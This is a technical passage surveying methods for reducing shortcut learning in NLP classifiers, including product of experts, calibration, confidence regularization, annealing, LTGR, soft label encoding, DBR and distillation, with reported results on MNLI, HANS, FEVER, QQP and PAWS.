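The table shows Xiong and colleagues' results for BERT with the product of experts, averaged over five runs. The calibration error is the biased model's error on its training data, in percentage points, measured with a variant of ECE that covers the probability of every label, not only the predicted one. The "shallow" biased model is a BERT model fine-tuned on only 2,000 MNLI examples.

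| Training data and biased model | Calibration method | Calibration error | In-distribution accuracy | Cost | Challenge-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, word overlap | None | 9.8 | 82.8 | 1.4 | HANS 68.1 |
| | Temperature | 7.7 | 83.9 | 0.3 | HANS 69.1 |
| | Dirichlet | 4.5 | 84.1 | 0.1 | HANS 70.7 |
| MNLI, hypothesis only | None | 3.0 | 83.2 | 1.0 | Hard subset 79.4 |
| | Temperature | 2.4 | 82.9 | 1.3 | Hard subset 79.6 |
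| | Dirichlet | 0.9 | 82.7 | 1.5 | Hard subset 79.4 |
| MNLI, shallow | None | 7.4 | 80.7 | 3.5 | HANS 69.0 |
| | Temperature | 3.1 | 82.1 | 2.1 | HANS 69.9 |
| | Dirichlet | 1.5 | 82.3 | 1.9 | HANS 70.7 |
| FEVER, claim only | None | 7.1 | 84.0 | 3.1 | Symmetric 62.0 (v1), 65.9 (v2) |
| | Temperature | 6.2 | 82.0 | 5.1 | Symmetric 63.3, 66.4 |
| | Dirichlet | 1.7 | 87.1 | 0.0 | Symmetric 65.9, 69.1 |

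With the overlap model, calibration removed nearly all of the drop in in-distribution accuracy. The in-distribution gain of 1.3 points is much larger than the variation between runs. The HANS gain of 2.6 points is less certain because the uncalibrated scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. However, calibration also raised HANS accuracy with reweighting and with He and colleagues' version of the product of experts.

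Dirichlet calibration corrected the overlap model's confidence and also raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so the main model trained against a better predictor. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test of correcting confidence because it leaves accuracy unchanged, and it still reduced the drop in in-distribution performance from 1.4 points to 0.3.

The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, and calibrating it raised the cost from 1.0 to 1.5 points, as the theory predicts. Accuracy on the hard subset did not improve. Xiong and colleagues used a second hard subset, made of pairs whose labels go against known surface patterns in the hypothesis. Accuracy there rose only from 76.8% to 77.6%, with a standard deviation of more than two points.

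The FEVER results are harder to interpret. Temperature scaling increased the cost to 5.1 points, while Dirichlet calibration reduced it to zero. Xiong and colleagues note that label proportions differ between FEVER's training and development data, which can make a debiased model look better than it would on data with the training proportions.

The learned-mixin did not follow the pattern on HANS, where Dirichlet calibration of the overlap model lowered the learned-mixin's accuracy from 65.5% to 62.7%. The theorems do not cover this method because its main model rescales the biased model's confidence for each example and can undo the calibration.

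Xiong and colleagues also set the biased model's temperature by hand to values from 0.7 to 1.5. In-distribution accuracy rose as the biased model became less confident. This agrees with the theory but is not by itself evidence for calibration, because at a very high temperature the biased model gives all labels the same probability and the product of experts becomes ordinary training. The HANS results are needed to show that the correction still works.

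Xiong and colleagues did not test confidence regularization. Going by the toy set, calibration should make less difference there.

### Examples that the main model solves differently

Even a perfectly calibrated β describes only the biased model. If the biased model labels a pair correctly because of the word "never", the main model may have reached the same answer by comparing the two sentences. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested how often this happens by looking at "easy" examples, which both models classify correctly.

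To find out which words a model relied on, they deleted one token at a time and recorded how far the raw score of the correct label fell:

$$e_j = z_c(x) - z_c(x \text{ without token } j)$$

This gives each model one number per token in every example. They compared the main model's numbers with each biased model's by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the same tokens matter in the same proportions. The main model was an ordinarily trained BERT-base. One biased model was a BERT-base that received only the hypothesis or claim, so for this model they compared only the tokens both models received. The other was TinyBERT, a much smaller model that received the whole input.

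Two annotators then compared the lists of token effects for 250 easy examples in each of the four settings and judged whether the two models had used similar evidence. They agreed on 87.5% to 90% of the examples they both judged. The probability that an example they called similar had a higher cosine similarity than one they called different was 0.93 to 0.97. Amirkhani and Pilehvar used these judgments to set a cut-off for cosine similarity, and counted every easy example below it as one the two models treated differently.

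| Data | Biased model | Easy examples, share of all | Treated differently, share of easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Hypothesis only | 54.8% | 32.0% |
| MNLI | TinyBERT | 62.0% | 32.4% |
| FEVER | Claim only | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| FEVER | TinyBERT | 66.6% | 49.5% |

In FEVER, the differences were most common when the evidence supported the claim and least common when it refuted it. The hypothesis-only setting in MNLI had the same pattern, with contradictions the least affected. On contradictions, the main model usually relied on the same cues as the biased model, which fits the strong link between negation and that label. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest reducing the weight of supported claims less than other examples.

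They conclude that reducing the weight of every example a biased model gets right wastes training data. However, they also point out that a main model that treats an example differently from the biased model may just be using another shortcut. In the human check, the annotators judged the token effects, so their agreement shows that cosine similarity summarizes those effects well, but not that deleting single words captures everything a model relies on. For example, if either of two words is enough for a prediction, deleting one has little effect.

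Another objection to restoring the weight of these examples is that reweighting works by balancing the labels among all pairs with the shortcut, regardless of how the main model handles each pair. Suppose the main model solves 30 of the 90 entailed pairs in the toy set properly, and those 30 get their full weight back. Entailment would then have a total weight of 36 (30 × 1 + 60 × 0.1), compared with 9 for the exceptions, so overlap would again point to entailment in 80% of the weighted data.

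Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, turned the finding into a training method. They compare the two models' token scores during training, using gradients in place of deletions, and mix two losses:

$$L = r\,L_{\text{PoE}} + \lambda\,(1-r)\,L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant and $r$ is the similarity, adjusted so that examples the combined models still get wrong are trained mostly with the product of experts. When the two models rely on different tokens, training is close to ordinary.

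On MNLI, with TinyBERT as the biased model, the plain product of experts scored 81.1% in-distribution and 68.0% on HANS, compared with 84.7% and 62.9% for ordinary BERT. The new loss scored 82.8% and 68.1%, recovering almost half of the lost in-distribution accuracy without lowering accuracy on HANS. Adding a fixed amount of ordinary loss, without using the similarity, recovered more in-distribution accuracy (83.3%) but scored only 66.6% on HANS. On FEVER, using the similarity raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 65.2% to 67.0% and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 86.1% to 85.5%. The gain on FEVER-Symmetric could be chance, since the standard deviation over six runs was about two points.

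Modarressi and colleagues reran the older methods using the published code and often got different results from the original papers. On FEVER, they found that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts lowered in-distribution accuracy by 0.8 points, whereas the original paper had reported a gain of half a point.

### A shallow model that finds the shortcuts itself

Both faults become more likely when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. In their follow-up paper, Utama and colleagues obtained β by fine-tuning a copy of BERT on a small random sample of the training data, without a list of suspect features.

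The idea of stopping training early to get a biased model came from an experiment with an artificial shortcut. Researchers added a number that stood for one of the labels to 30% of the hypotheses in MNLI. The number matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of these examples, depending on the version. Early in training, BERT reached 100% accuracy on test data where the number was always right and nearly 0% where it was always wrong. By the end of training on the 90% version, the two scores were 97.1% and 61.7%. BERT had learned the shortcut first and the task later, so a model stopped early should behave much like a biased model.

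An early checkpoint's confidence was too low to be useful, with a probability of only about 0.4 for most of the labels it predicted. Utama and colleagues therefore trained the shallow model for several passes over a small sample, using three passes over 2,000 examples for MNLI and four passes over 500 examples for QQP. They looked for settings in which the model was right on 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples but made more than 90% of its predictions with confidence above 0.9.

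These criteria select an overconfident model, since its average confidence must exceed its accuracy by at least 14 points. Utama and colleagues consider this important for identifying biased examples, and a model equally unsure about every example would flag none. But Xiong and colleagues built their shallow model the same way, and applying temperature scaling to it reduced the drop in in-distribution accuracy from 3.5 to 2.1 points without lowering HANS accuracy. The shallow model needs some confidence to be useful, but apparently less than these criteria require.

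The results below are accuracies for MNLI and HANS, and F1 scores for QQP and PAWS. All three debiasing methods use a shallow model as the biased model.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 92.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| Example reweighting | 81.4 | 68.6 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 43.7 | 69.9 |
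| Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 | 77.4 | 87.7 | 44.1 | 69.4 |
| Confidence regularization | 83.9 | 67.7 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 49.2 | 33.1 |

Accuracy on MNLI fell by 3.8 points with the product of experts and 3.1 with reweighting, but only 0.6 with confidence regularization, whose gain on HANS was less than a point smaller than theirs. This is the strongest case for softening targets when the bias signal is crude. On FEVER, confidence regularization raised in-distribution accuracy from 85.6% to 87.9% and accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 63.1% to 66.1%, though the mismatch in label proportions makes the in-distribution gain less reliable.

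On QQP, confidence regularization lost 4.0 points of F1 on duplicates, the product of experts lost 10.5, and reweighting lost 12.2. On PAWS non-duplicates, confidence regularization again gained much less than the other two methods, but they still scored below the F1 of about 84 that a model would get by always answering "non-duplicate". Both also did worse than ordinary BERT on PAWS duplicates.

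The shallow model's overconfidence explains only part of the in-distribution drop on MNLI, since about two points remained after Xiong and colleagues calibrated the model. The rest may come from flagging too many examples as biased. Ten shallow models trained by Utama and colleagues correctly labeled 56% to 59% of the MNLI development pairs that a simple overlap model gets wrong, and 48% to 50% of those that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. They must have solved these pairs by some other means, either an unknown shortcut or real comprehension, and β does not show which.

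The shallow model's broader signal may also have an advantage. With features designed for overlap, confidence regularization hardly improved accuracy on the HANS items that only reuse words from the premise. With the shallow model, it reached 80.0% on these items, compared with 73.9% for ordinary BERT.

### Annealing the correction

To recover some of the lost accuracy, Utama and colleagues weaken the correction gradually during training, which they call annealing. At training step $t$ out of $T$, they replace the shallow model's probabilities with

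$$b_{i,k}^{(t)} = \frac{b_{i,k}^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_m b_{i,m}^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - t\,\frac{1-a}{T}$$

The exponent falls linearly from 1 to a chosen minimum $a$. The correction stays at full strength if $a = 1$, while if $a = 0$ the shallow model's probabilities are uniform by the end, so the last steps are the same as ordinary training.

Utama and colleagues used $a = 0.8$ in their main experiments. If the shallow model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the correct label and 0.01 to each of the other two, β falls from 0.98 to 0.95 during training, and the example's weight, 1 − β, more than doubles from 0.02 to 0.05.

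| Method with annealing | MNLI | HANS | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example reweighting | 82.3 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 88.6 | 46.4 | 61.8 |
| Product of experts | 81.9 | 66.8 | 80.7 | 89.3 | 47.4 | 59.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3 | 67.1 | 85.0 | 91.3 | 48.8 | 28.7 |

Annealing recovered 1.2 of the 3.8 points that the product of experts had lost on MNLI, and 0.9 of the 3.1 that reweighting had lost. Confidence regularization had lost less and ended 0.2 points below ordinary BERT. On QQP, F1 on duplicates rose, while performance on PAWS non-duplicates fell by 8 to 10 points for reweighting and the product of experts, and by about 4 for confidence regularization.

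Annealing may help partly by calibrating the shallow model, because annealing to 0.8 raises that model's temperature from 1 to 1.25. Xiong and colleagues instead fitted one temperature and kept it throughout training. Starting from the same MNLI accuracy of 80.7%, they reached 82.1%, recovering about as much as annealing did. HANS accuracy rose by 0.9 points, whereas it fell by 1.7 with annealing. The comparison is slightly biased towards calibration, because they took the calibrated models from the second-to-last training pass after seeing that these models did well on HANS sooner. It still suggests that a correction of the right size throughout training is at least as good as one that starts too strong and fades.

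Further annealing brings the shortcut back. Utama and colleagues lowered $a$ from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2, using example reweighting on QQP. PAWS scores fell as $a$ fell, and they judged the trade-off reasonable down to 0.6. At $a = 0$, the model was back at the level of ordinary training, even though the correction had been at more than half strength for the first half of training. BERT can evidently pick up a shortcut late in training as well as early, so a strong correction at the start does not protect it once the shortcut becomes useful again.

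### Transfer to other inference datasets

HANS and PAWS test only for overlap, so they cannot show whether a broader bias signal makes a model more robust in general. Utama and colleagues therefore took the confidence-regularized models that got their bias signal from the shallow model and also tested them on SICK, SciTail, a three-label version of RTE and the GLUE diagnostic set. The version with overlap features had gained accuracy on two of these datasets and lost accuracy on the other two. The table gives each model's accuracy.

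| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Shallow model | Shallow model with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| RTE | 63.6 | 64.1 | 64.2 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6 | 59.0 | 59.1 |

The shallow model improved accuracy on all four datasets, by 1.1 points on average, compared with 0.4 for the overlap features. Utama and colleagues conclude that correcting for several shortcuts at once generalizes better than correcting for one. The evidence supports this only weakly, because SICK accounts for most of the average gain, the unannealed model gains half a point or less on each of the other datasets, and the paper gives no standard deviations for these scores. The annealed model has the better trade-off. It keeps nearly all of the average gain and loses only 0.2 points on MNLI, compared with 0.6 for the unannealed model.

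## Other methods that soften or mix the teacher's targets

Later methods changed the bias signal used in confidence regularization, the way that signal alters the teacher's targets, or both. Power scaling by β never changes which label ranks first. Whether the new targets can do so is important for in-distribution accuracy.

### A measured shortcut degree

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, keep the power formula but replace β with a shortcut degree $b_i$, which they calculate from an ordinarily trained model. Their method, LTGR, needs no separate biased model.

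One part of the shortcut degree depends on individual words. For each word $w$ and label $y$, the researchers compute the local mutual information

$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

This value is high for frequent words that strongly suggest a label. The top 5% of words for each label are mostly function words, numbers, punctuation and negations. The researchers then use integrated gradients, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, to find the two words that contributed most. This part of the score is 1 if either word is in the top 5%, and 0 otherwise. It is 1 for 51.3% of MNLI examples and 26.9% of FEVER examples.

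The other part depends on when the model learned to solve the example. Du and colleagues expect a model to pick up shortcuts early, so they compare the model after one pass through the data with the final model. If the two predict different labels, this part is 0. If they agree, it is the cosine similarity between their word contributions. The shortcut degree is the sum of both parts, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

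Unlike β, this measure does not depend on whether the shortcut leads to the correct label. If the final model has corrected an early mistake on an exception, the time-based part is 0 and $b_i$ is at most about one half. If the model still gets the exception wrong for the same reason as before, $b_i$ can be high, which flattens the teacher's wrong answer. With β, the student would learn that answer almost unchanged.

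The student also learns from the annotator's label. Its loss is equivalent to the cross-entropy with a mixed target

$$r_{i,j} = (1-\alpha)\,y_{i,j} + \alpha\, s_{i,j}$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the teacher's flattened output, $y_{i,j}$ is 1 for the annotator's label and 0 for the others, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. Take the judge and actor pair that misled the teacher, with 0.70 for entailment and 0.25 for the correct label, contradiction. If $b_i$ is 0.9, flattening brings these to 0.37 and 0.34, and adding the label gives 0.30 for entailment and 0.47 for contradiction. The mixed target can thus overrule the teacher, but only in favour of the annotator's label. If $b_i$ is 0.05, entailment stays ahead, at 0.55 to 0.41.

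The table gives accuracies for BERT-base, averaged over three runs.

| Method | MNLI | Hard subset | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2 | 75.4 | 52.2 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 62.4 |
| Example reweighting | 83.5 | 76.8 | 57.3 | 84.3 | 56.4 | 64.9 |
| Product of experts | 82.2 | 77.1 | 58.6 | 82.4 | 58.1 | 64.3 |
| LTGR | 84.4 | 77.1 | 58.0 | 85.5 | 57.9 | 65.0 |
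| LTGR, shuffled degrees | 84.2 | 73.7 | 55.3 | | | |

On every challenge set, LTGR either beat the product of experts or came within 0.6 points of it, and it lost no in-distribution accuracy. Its HANS score is still lower than the 61.1% that the ordinary BERT model scored in Utama and colleagues' experiments. Du and colleagues put a recurrent network on top of BERT as the classifier, and they suspect it made the model rely more on shortcuts.

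The last row is a control that Utama and colleagues did not run. Du and colleagues assigned the shortcut degrees to random training examples, which kept the amount of softening the same but removed the information about shortcuts. MNLI accuracy did not change. HANS accuracy was still 3.1 points above ordinary training, about half the full gain, but accuracy on the hard subset fell 1.7 points below ordinary training. In this experiment, much of the robustness depended on softening the right examples, but in-distribution accuracy did not. The HANS result is less certain because HANS scores are noisy and there were only three runs, with no standard deviations.

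Du and colleagues also tested a planted shortcut that had almost no exceptions. They added an unusual quotation mark to the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples in MNLI, then added it to every example in the hard subset. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, labeled all of these test examples as entailment. With LTGR, it got 30.5% of the contradictions and 17.5% of the neutral examples right, and its accuracy on ordinary MNLI data stayed at about 82%. The shortcut still decided most of the predictions, but softer targets may have made the mark weaker evidence, so that other words could sometimes outweigh it.

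### A debiased teacher alongside the label

*Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (Niu and Zhang, 2021) uses two teachers, one that relies on the shortcut and one meant to avoid it. Both come from an existing debiased model. In the learned-mixin, for example, the combined prediction is the in-distribution teacher and the main model's own prediction is the out-of-distribution teacher. Neither teacher trains on out-of-distribution data.

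Let $L^{\text{in}}_i$ and $L^{\text{out}}_i$ be the cross-entropy losses of the two teachers on example $i$, and let $o_{i,j}$ be the probability that the out-of-distribution teacher gives to label $j$. The student's target is

$$r_{i,j} = w_i\, y_{i,j} + (1-w_i)\, o_{i,j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{L^{\text{in}}_i}{L^{\text{in}}_i + L^{\text{out}}_i}$$

If an example is much easier for the in-distribution teacher than for the other teacher, the shortcut probably helped, so the target follows the out-of-distribution teacher. If the example is harder for the in-distribution teacher, the target stays close to the label. The in-distribution teacher affects only the weights, because Niu and Zhang use the more accurate annotated label in place of its output.

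Power scaling makes an ordinary teacher less certain, whereas this method replaces part of the target with a debiased model's answer. The answer can rank the labels differently. Consider again the pair with a 0.6 probability of entailment, to which the ideal product-of-experts model gives only 0.14. Suppose that the two teachers give it exactly these probabilities. The target for entailment is then 0.32 if the annotator chose entailment and 0.02 otherwise, with an average of

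$$0.6 \times 0.32 + 0.4 \times 0.02 \approx 0.20$$

On such pairs, an ideal student would predict non-entailment and lose in-distribution accuracy, as the product of experts does. But when both teachers do equally well on an example, the label gets half the weight and always ranks first.

Niu and Zhang's main experiments are on questions about images, and they did not test inference datasets. Models often guess the answer to a question about an image from the question alone. In VQA-CP v2, for example, the usual answer to questions about sports is "tennis" in the training data and "baseball" in the test data. VQA v2 serves as the in-distribution test. The debiased model here is the learned-mixin with its entropy penalty.

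| Method | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 39.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Student of the out-of-distribution teacher only | 59.1 | 52.9 |
| Student of both teachers, equal weights | 64.1 | 45.7 |
| Introspective distillation | 62.1 | 51.3 |

Introspective distillation recovered 5.7 of the 7.1 points that the learned-mixin had lost in-distribution, and lost 0.7 points on VQA-CP v2. Distilling the out-of-distribution teacher alone recovered 2.7 points, so the weighted mixture did not account for the whole gain. The weights mattered for robustness, since weighting the two teachers' outputs equally led to a much lower score on VQA-CP v2. On held-out examples from the VQA-CP v2 training data, a closer match to the out-of-distribution test, introspective distillation raised the learned-mixin's accuracy from 58.4% to 63.7%.

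For reading comprehension, Niu and Zhang trained BERT only on SQuAD questions whose answer was in the first sentence of the passage. They used a variant of their method in which each weight is 0 or 1. On test questions of the same kind, ordinary BERT had an F1 score of 86.4, the learned-mixin 85.2 and introspective distillation 87.0. When the answer was in a later sentence, the scores were 16.2, 79.8 and 80.0. The introspective distillation student did better than ordinary BERT on both kinds of question, but this shortcut is extreme and much easier to identify than those in MNLI. Niu and Zhang say the main limitation of their method is that it depends heavily on the out-of-distribution teacher.

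### An extra class

He, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, move part of the target to an extra class that has no meaning in the task. If the correct label is the second of three, the target changes from (0, 1, 0) to

$$(0,\; 1-d_i,\; 0,\; d_i), \qquad d_i = \log_{1.48}(m_i + 0.2)$$

Here $m_i$ is the confidence of an ordinarily trained teacher. The formula applies only above a confidence threshold (0.9 for MNLI and 0.88 for FEVER), and examples below it keep their original label. A confidence of 0.99 gives a $d_i$ of 0.44. The student trains on the original labels for two passes through the data before switching to the new targets. At test time, it ignores the extra class.

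The correct label always keeps the highest target probability, because $d_i$ cannot exceed 0.47. The method ignores the teacher's probabilities for the wrong labels, so it also avoids passing on the teacher's mistakes. But the teacher's confidence is a crude signal of bias, since the teacher may be confident because an example contains a shortcut, is easy or has been memorized. On FEVER, the teacher's confidence was above 0.9 for more than 90% of in-distribution examples and about 80% of challenge examples, so most training examples probably get similar targets.

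The extra class also works differently from ordinary softening. Let $p_{i,e}$ be the student's probability for the extra class, and $q_{i,c} = p_{i,c}/(1-p_{i,e})$ its probability for the correct label once the extra class is gone. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$L = -(1-d_i)\log q_{i,c} \;-\; \bigl[(1-d_i)\log(1-p_{i,e}) + d_i \log p_{i,e}\bigr]$$

The first part reweights examples by $1-d_i$, and the second trains the student to predict $d_i$. So the method is a mild form of reweighting with an additional task, and the target for the real labels is no softer than before. Since $d_i$ depends on the teacher's confidence and not on β, an example that breaks a shortcut gets no extra weight unless the teacher is unsure about it.

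On MNLI, soft label encoding lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 81.2% and raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.1%. Example reweighting with a shallow biased model loses about as much accuracy on MNLI. The weights in soft label encoding never fall below 0.53, so reweighting alone seems unlikely to explain its loss. The additional task may have contributed, but He, Deng and colleagues did not test this.

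Results on FEVER were better. In-distribution accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.5%, and accuracy on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric rose from 55.1% to 60.3% and from 62.2% to 66.9%. Without the two initial passes on the original labels, the scores were 86.6%, 57.7% and 63.9%. With RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pre-trained relative of BERT, in-distribution accuracy fell by 0.2 points and the two FEVER-Symmetric scores rose by 4.0 and 2.8 points. The mismatch in FEVER's label proportions again makes the in-distribution gain with BERT hard to interpret. He, Deng and colleagues also chose the thresholds to maximize the debiasing effect, which may have slightly inflated the FEVER-Symmetric scores.

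### Predictions with and without likely shortcut words

Divergence-based regularization, introduced in *DBR* in 2025, keeps the original labels at full weight. An ordinarily trained BERT model first identifies the three words in each example that contribute most to the correct label, again by integrated gradients. During training, the method hides some of these words and penalizes the main model if its prediction changes. The loss is

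$$L = -\log p_{i,c} + \lambda\,\text{JSD}\bigl(p_i,\; p_i^{\text{masked}}\bigr)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two predictions from their mean. It is zero if the predictions are the same. The strength $\lambda$ is 1.5 for MNLI and QQP and 3 for FEVER.

Hiding important words can destroy the meaning of a sentence, so the method hides them only some of the time. A small classifier predicts the label from the three words, and the more its probabilities differ between labels, the more likely the method is to hide the words. The table lists this as variable masking and compares it with masking in every example.

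| Test data | Ordinary training | Variable masking | Masking always |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 68.6 | 67.4 |
| MNLI hard subset | 77.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 86.4 | 85.4 |
| Symmetric v1 | 55.1 | 59.2 | 55.1 |
| Symmetric v2 | 63.1 | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.8 | 41.2 |

With variable masking, the method gained 6.2 points on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI, and gained 8.3 points on PAWS while losing 0.3 on QQP. Confidence regularization had gained 5.5 points on PAWS while losing about 1.9 on QQP. Softened targets are therefore not the only way to keep in-distribution accuracy. The method has no teacher whose label order the student could inherit, and the penalty could still change a decision if the hidden words determine the label. PAWS accuracy also remains far below the 71.8% that a model would get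 by always answering "non-duplicate". Some of the gain could come from giving that answer more often, which can't be checked without separate scores for the two classes.

The small classifier is a doubtful measure of reliance on shortcuts, because it may have access to much more than shortcuts. It reached 97.25% accuracy on held-out MNLI training examples, whereas biased models given only the hypothesis or only unordered words reached about 53% and 66%. The classifier's input is BERT's vectors for the three words, which can contain information from the whole sentence pair, and the choice of words already depends on the correct label.

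The scores *DBR* gives for rival methods, mostly copied from earlier papers, are also hard to compare because some come from experiments with known shortcuts and others from experiments that detected bias automatically. The MNLI scores for confidence regularization, the product of experts and example reweighting come from experiments in which Utama and colleagues used a shallow model to find biased examples, while the learned-mixin's scores come from experiments with known shortcuts. Confidence regularization therefore appears slightly weaker than divergence-based regularization, but it did about equally well when it used features designed for word overlap (84.3% on MNLI and 69.1% on HANS).

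The table in *DBR* probably mixes different measures, too. Its example-reweighting scores on QQP and PAWS, 85.2 and 57.4, closely match weighted averages of the F1 scores that Utama and colleagues reported with annealing, whereas the new method's scores appear to be accuracies. The caption names MNLI's mismatched development set, but some of the copied scores come from the matched set. He, Deng and colleagues' paper has a similar problem because it compares reweighting that uses an automatic bias signal with confidence regularization that uses known shortcuts.

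### Distilling debiased models

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tested whether distillation itself makes a student more robust. It used two families of language models, BERT and T5, and two of image models, ResNet and ViT, each in five sizes. It covered eight debiasing methods, including product of experts with either a hypothesis-only model or a two-layer BERT as the biased model. The language models were trained on MNLI and QQP, with HANS and PAWS as challenge sets.

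For each debiasing method, the researchers trained a teacher, a student that learned from it, and a model of the student's size trained without a teacher. They repeated every experiment three times. The students were usually less accurate than their teachers on both kinds of test, and generally up to five points behind on the language challenge sets. This is partly because most students were smaller than their teachers, so the model trained without a teacher is the better comparison.

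Compared with that model, distillation raised in-distribution accuracy but left challenge-set accuracy almost unchanged (within about one point on the language tasks), so the gap between the two tended to widen. Larger teachers did not reliably help. With ordinary training and the smallest student, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a base-sized one increased the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Students learned best from teachers close to their own size.

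These experiments do not directly test confidence regularization, because they differ from it in two ways. The teachers were mostly debiased models, whereas Utama and colleagues start with an ordinary teacher. The students also learned from outputs that were not scaled by β, so the distillation step did not specifically weaken the targets for biased examples. Cheng and colleagues partly attribute the poor results to the students' overconfidence, which the scaling is meant to correct.

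These results cast doubt on how much the teacher contributes. Cheng and colleagues found almost no average benefit on challenge sets across many models. The 3.3 points that self-distillation alone added on HANS in Utama and colleagues' ablation may therefore be specific to one model and dataset. Cheng and colleagues' in-distribution result also supports the possibility that distillation hid a small loss caused by the scaling. Other debiasing methods may also gain from a teacher, as the learned-mixin did in Niu and Zhang's experiments when a student learned from the debiased teacher alone.

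Changing the data helped more than changing the distillation procedure. Models trained with and without a teacher differed by 2.2 points in the gap between in-distribution and challenge accuracy, averaged over datasets and model families. Cheng and colleagues reduced this difference to 0.5 points by training on data designed to contain fewer shortcuts. Distilling through a series of gradually smaller models reduced it only to 1.6 points, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it only to 2.0.

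A student can also learn a shortcut from a teacher that does not use it. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) distilled large image models into smaller ones that had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. They placed a handwritten digit in a corner of some images. The digit always matched the kind of bird in the training data but was random in the test data. The teachers remained at least 97% accurate.

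The table gives the accuracy of students that learned only from the teacher's outputs, where guessing would give 20%.

| Teacher and student | No digits | Digits in half of the images | Digits in all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and a smaller ResNet18 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 |
| WideResNet101 and MBNetv4 | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 |
| ViTB16 and EffFormerv2 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 |

The targets almost always ranked the correct bird first, but the digits predicted those targets, so the students learned the digits. Preserving the teacher's label order can therefore protect in-distribution accuracy without making the student robust. Confidence regularization is meant to weaken the link between shortcut and target, but when every training image has a matching digit, there are no exceptions whose targets could stay confident.

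A method that also made the student's inner layers resemble the teacher's was much more robust, with accuracies of 86.4%, 66.9% and 58.3% when all images had digits. Chormai and colleagues tested only images with artificial shortcuts, and they chose the training settings using validation images with random digits. Such images would not be available if the shortcut were unknown. For language models, matching inner layers would also require a teacher that does not already rely on the shortcut, but the ordinary BERT teacher in confidence regularization does.

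## Whether the trade-off is inherent

Confidence regularization, LTGR and divergence-based regularization all gained accuracy on challenge sets at little or no in-distribution cost on MNLI. This suggests that the larger losses of the earlier methods were avoidable. But there is also a short argument that any method that really removes a shortcut must lose some accuracy:

1. The shortcut predicts the label in the in-distribution test data.
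2. It adds information beyond what the model extracts from the rest of the input.
3. A debiased model does not use the shortcut.
4. Therefore, the debiased model gets fewer answers right on that data.

The argument also requires the extra information to change some of the model's answers, not only its confidence, and the list omits this assumption.

### The shortcut in the test data

Premise 1 is almost certainly true, since a classifier that sees only the hypothesis does much better than guessing on MNLI's test data. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats shortcuts as valid features of in-distribution data and attributes the trade-off to training methods that eliminate them.

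The objection that accuracy based on crowd workers' habits is worthless concerns how much the lost accuracy matters, not whether a model loses it. The objection is plausible for telltale words, because ordinary users of an inference system don't have to make up contradictions as the workers did. Word overlap in QQP is different, because the questions come from Quora, where high overlap is probably a useful sign of duplicates. Honda and colleagues also note that extreme shifts do not always occur after deployment, so a system may need to handle data like its training data.

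### When the input settles the label

Word overlap and telltale words are part of the sentences, so anyone who reads a pair has already seen them. They add information only if they still help predict the label once the reader understands the pair.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study tasks where shortcuts add nothing. In photographs of celebrities, for example, hair colour alone determines whether the label is "blond", even if gender also predicts it. They call hair colour a perfect stable feature. Once it is known, the label no longer depends on the shortcut:

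$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{input}) = p(\text{label} \mid \text{stable feature})$$

The best classifier for the training data is then also the best for data where the shortcut relates differently to the label, so an ideal classifier would involve no trade-off.

Many inference pairs fit this description, including the ones about judges and actors, where grammar alone determines the answer. In less clear cases, a shortcut can be evidence of what the annotator intended. A worker asked to write a contradiction may have written a sentence with "never" that many readers would call neutral. If the pair is still labeled a contradiction, "never" helps predict the label.

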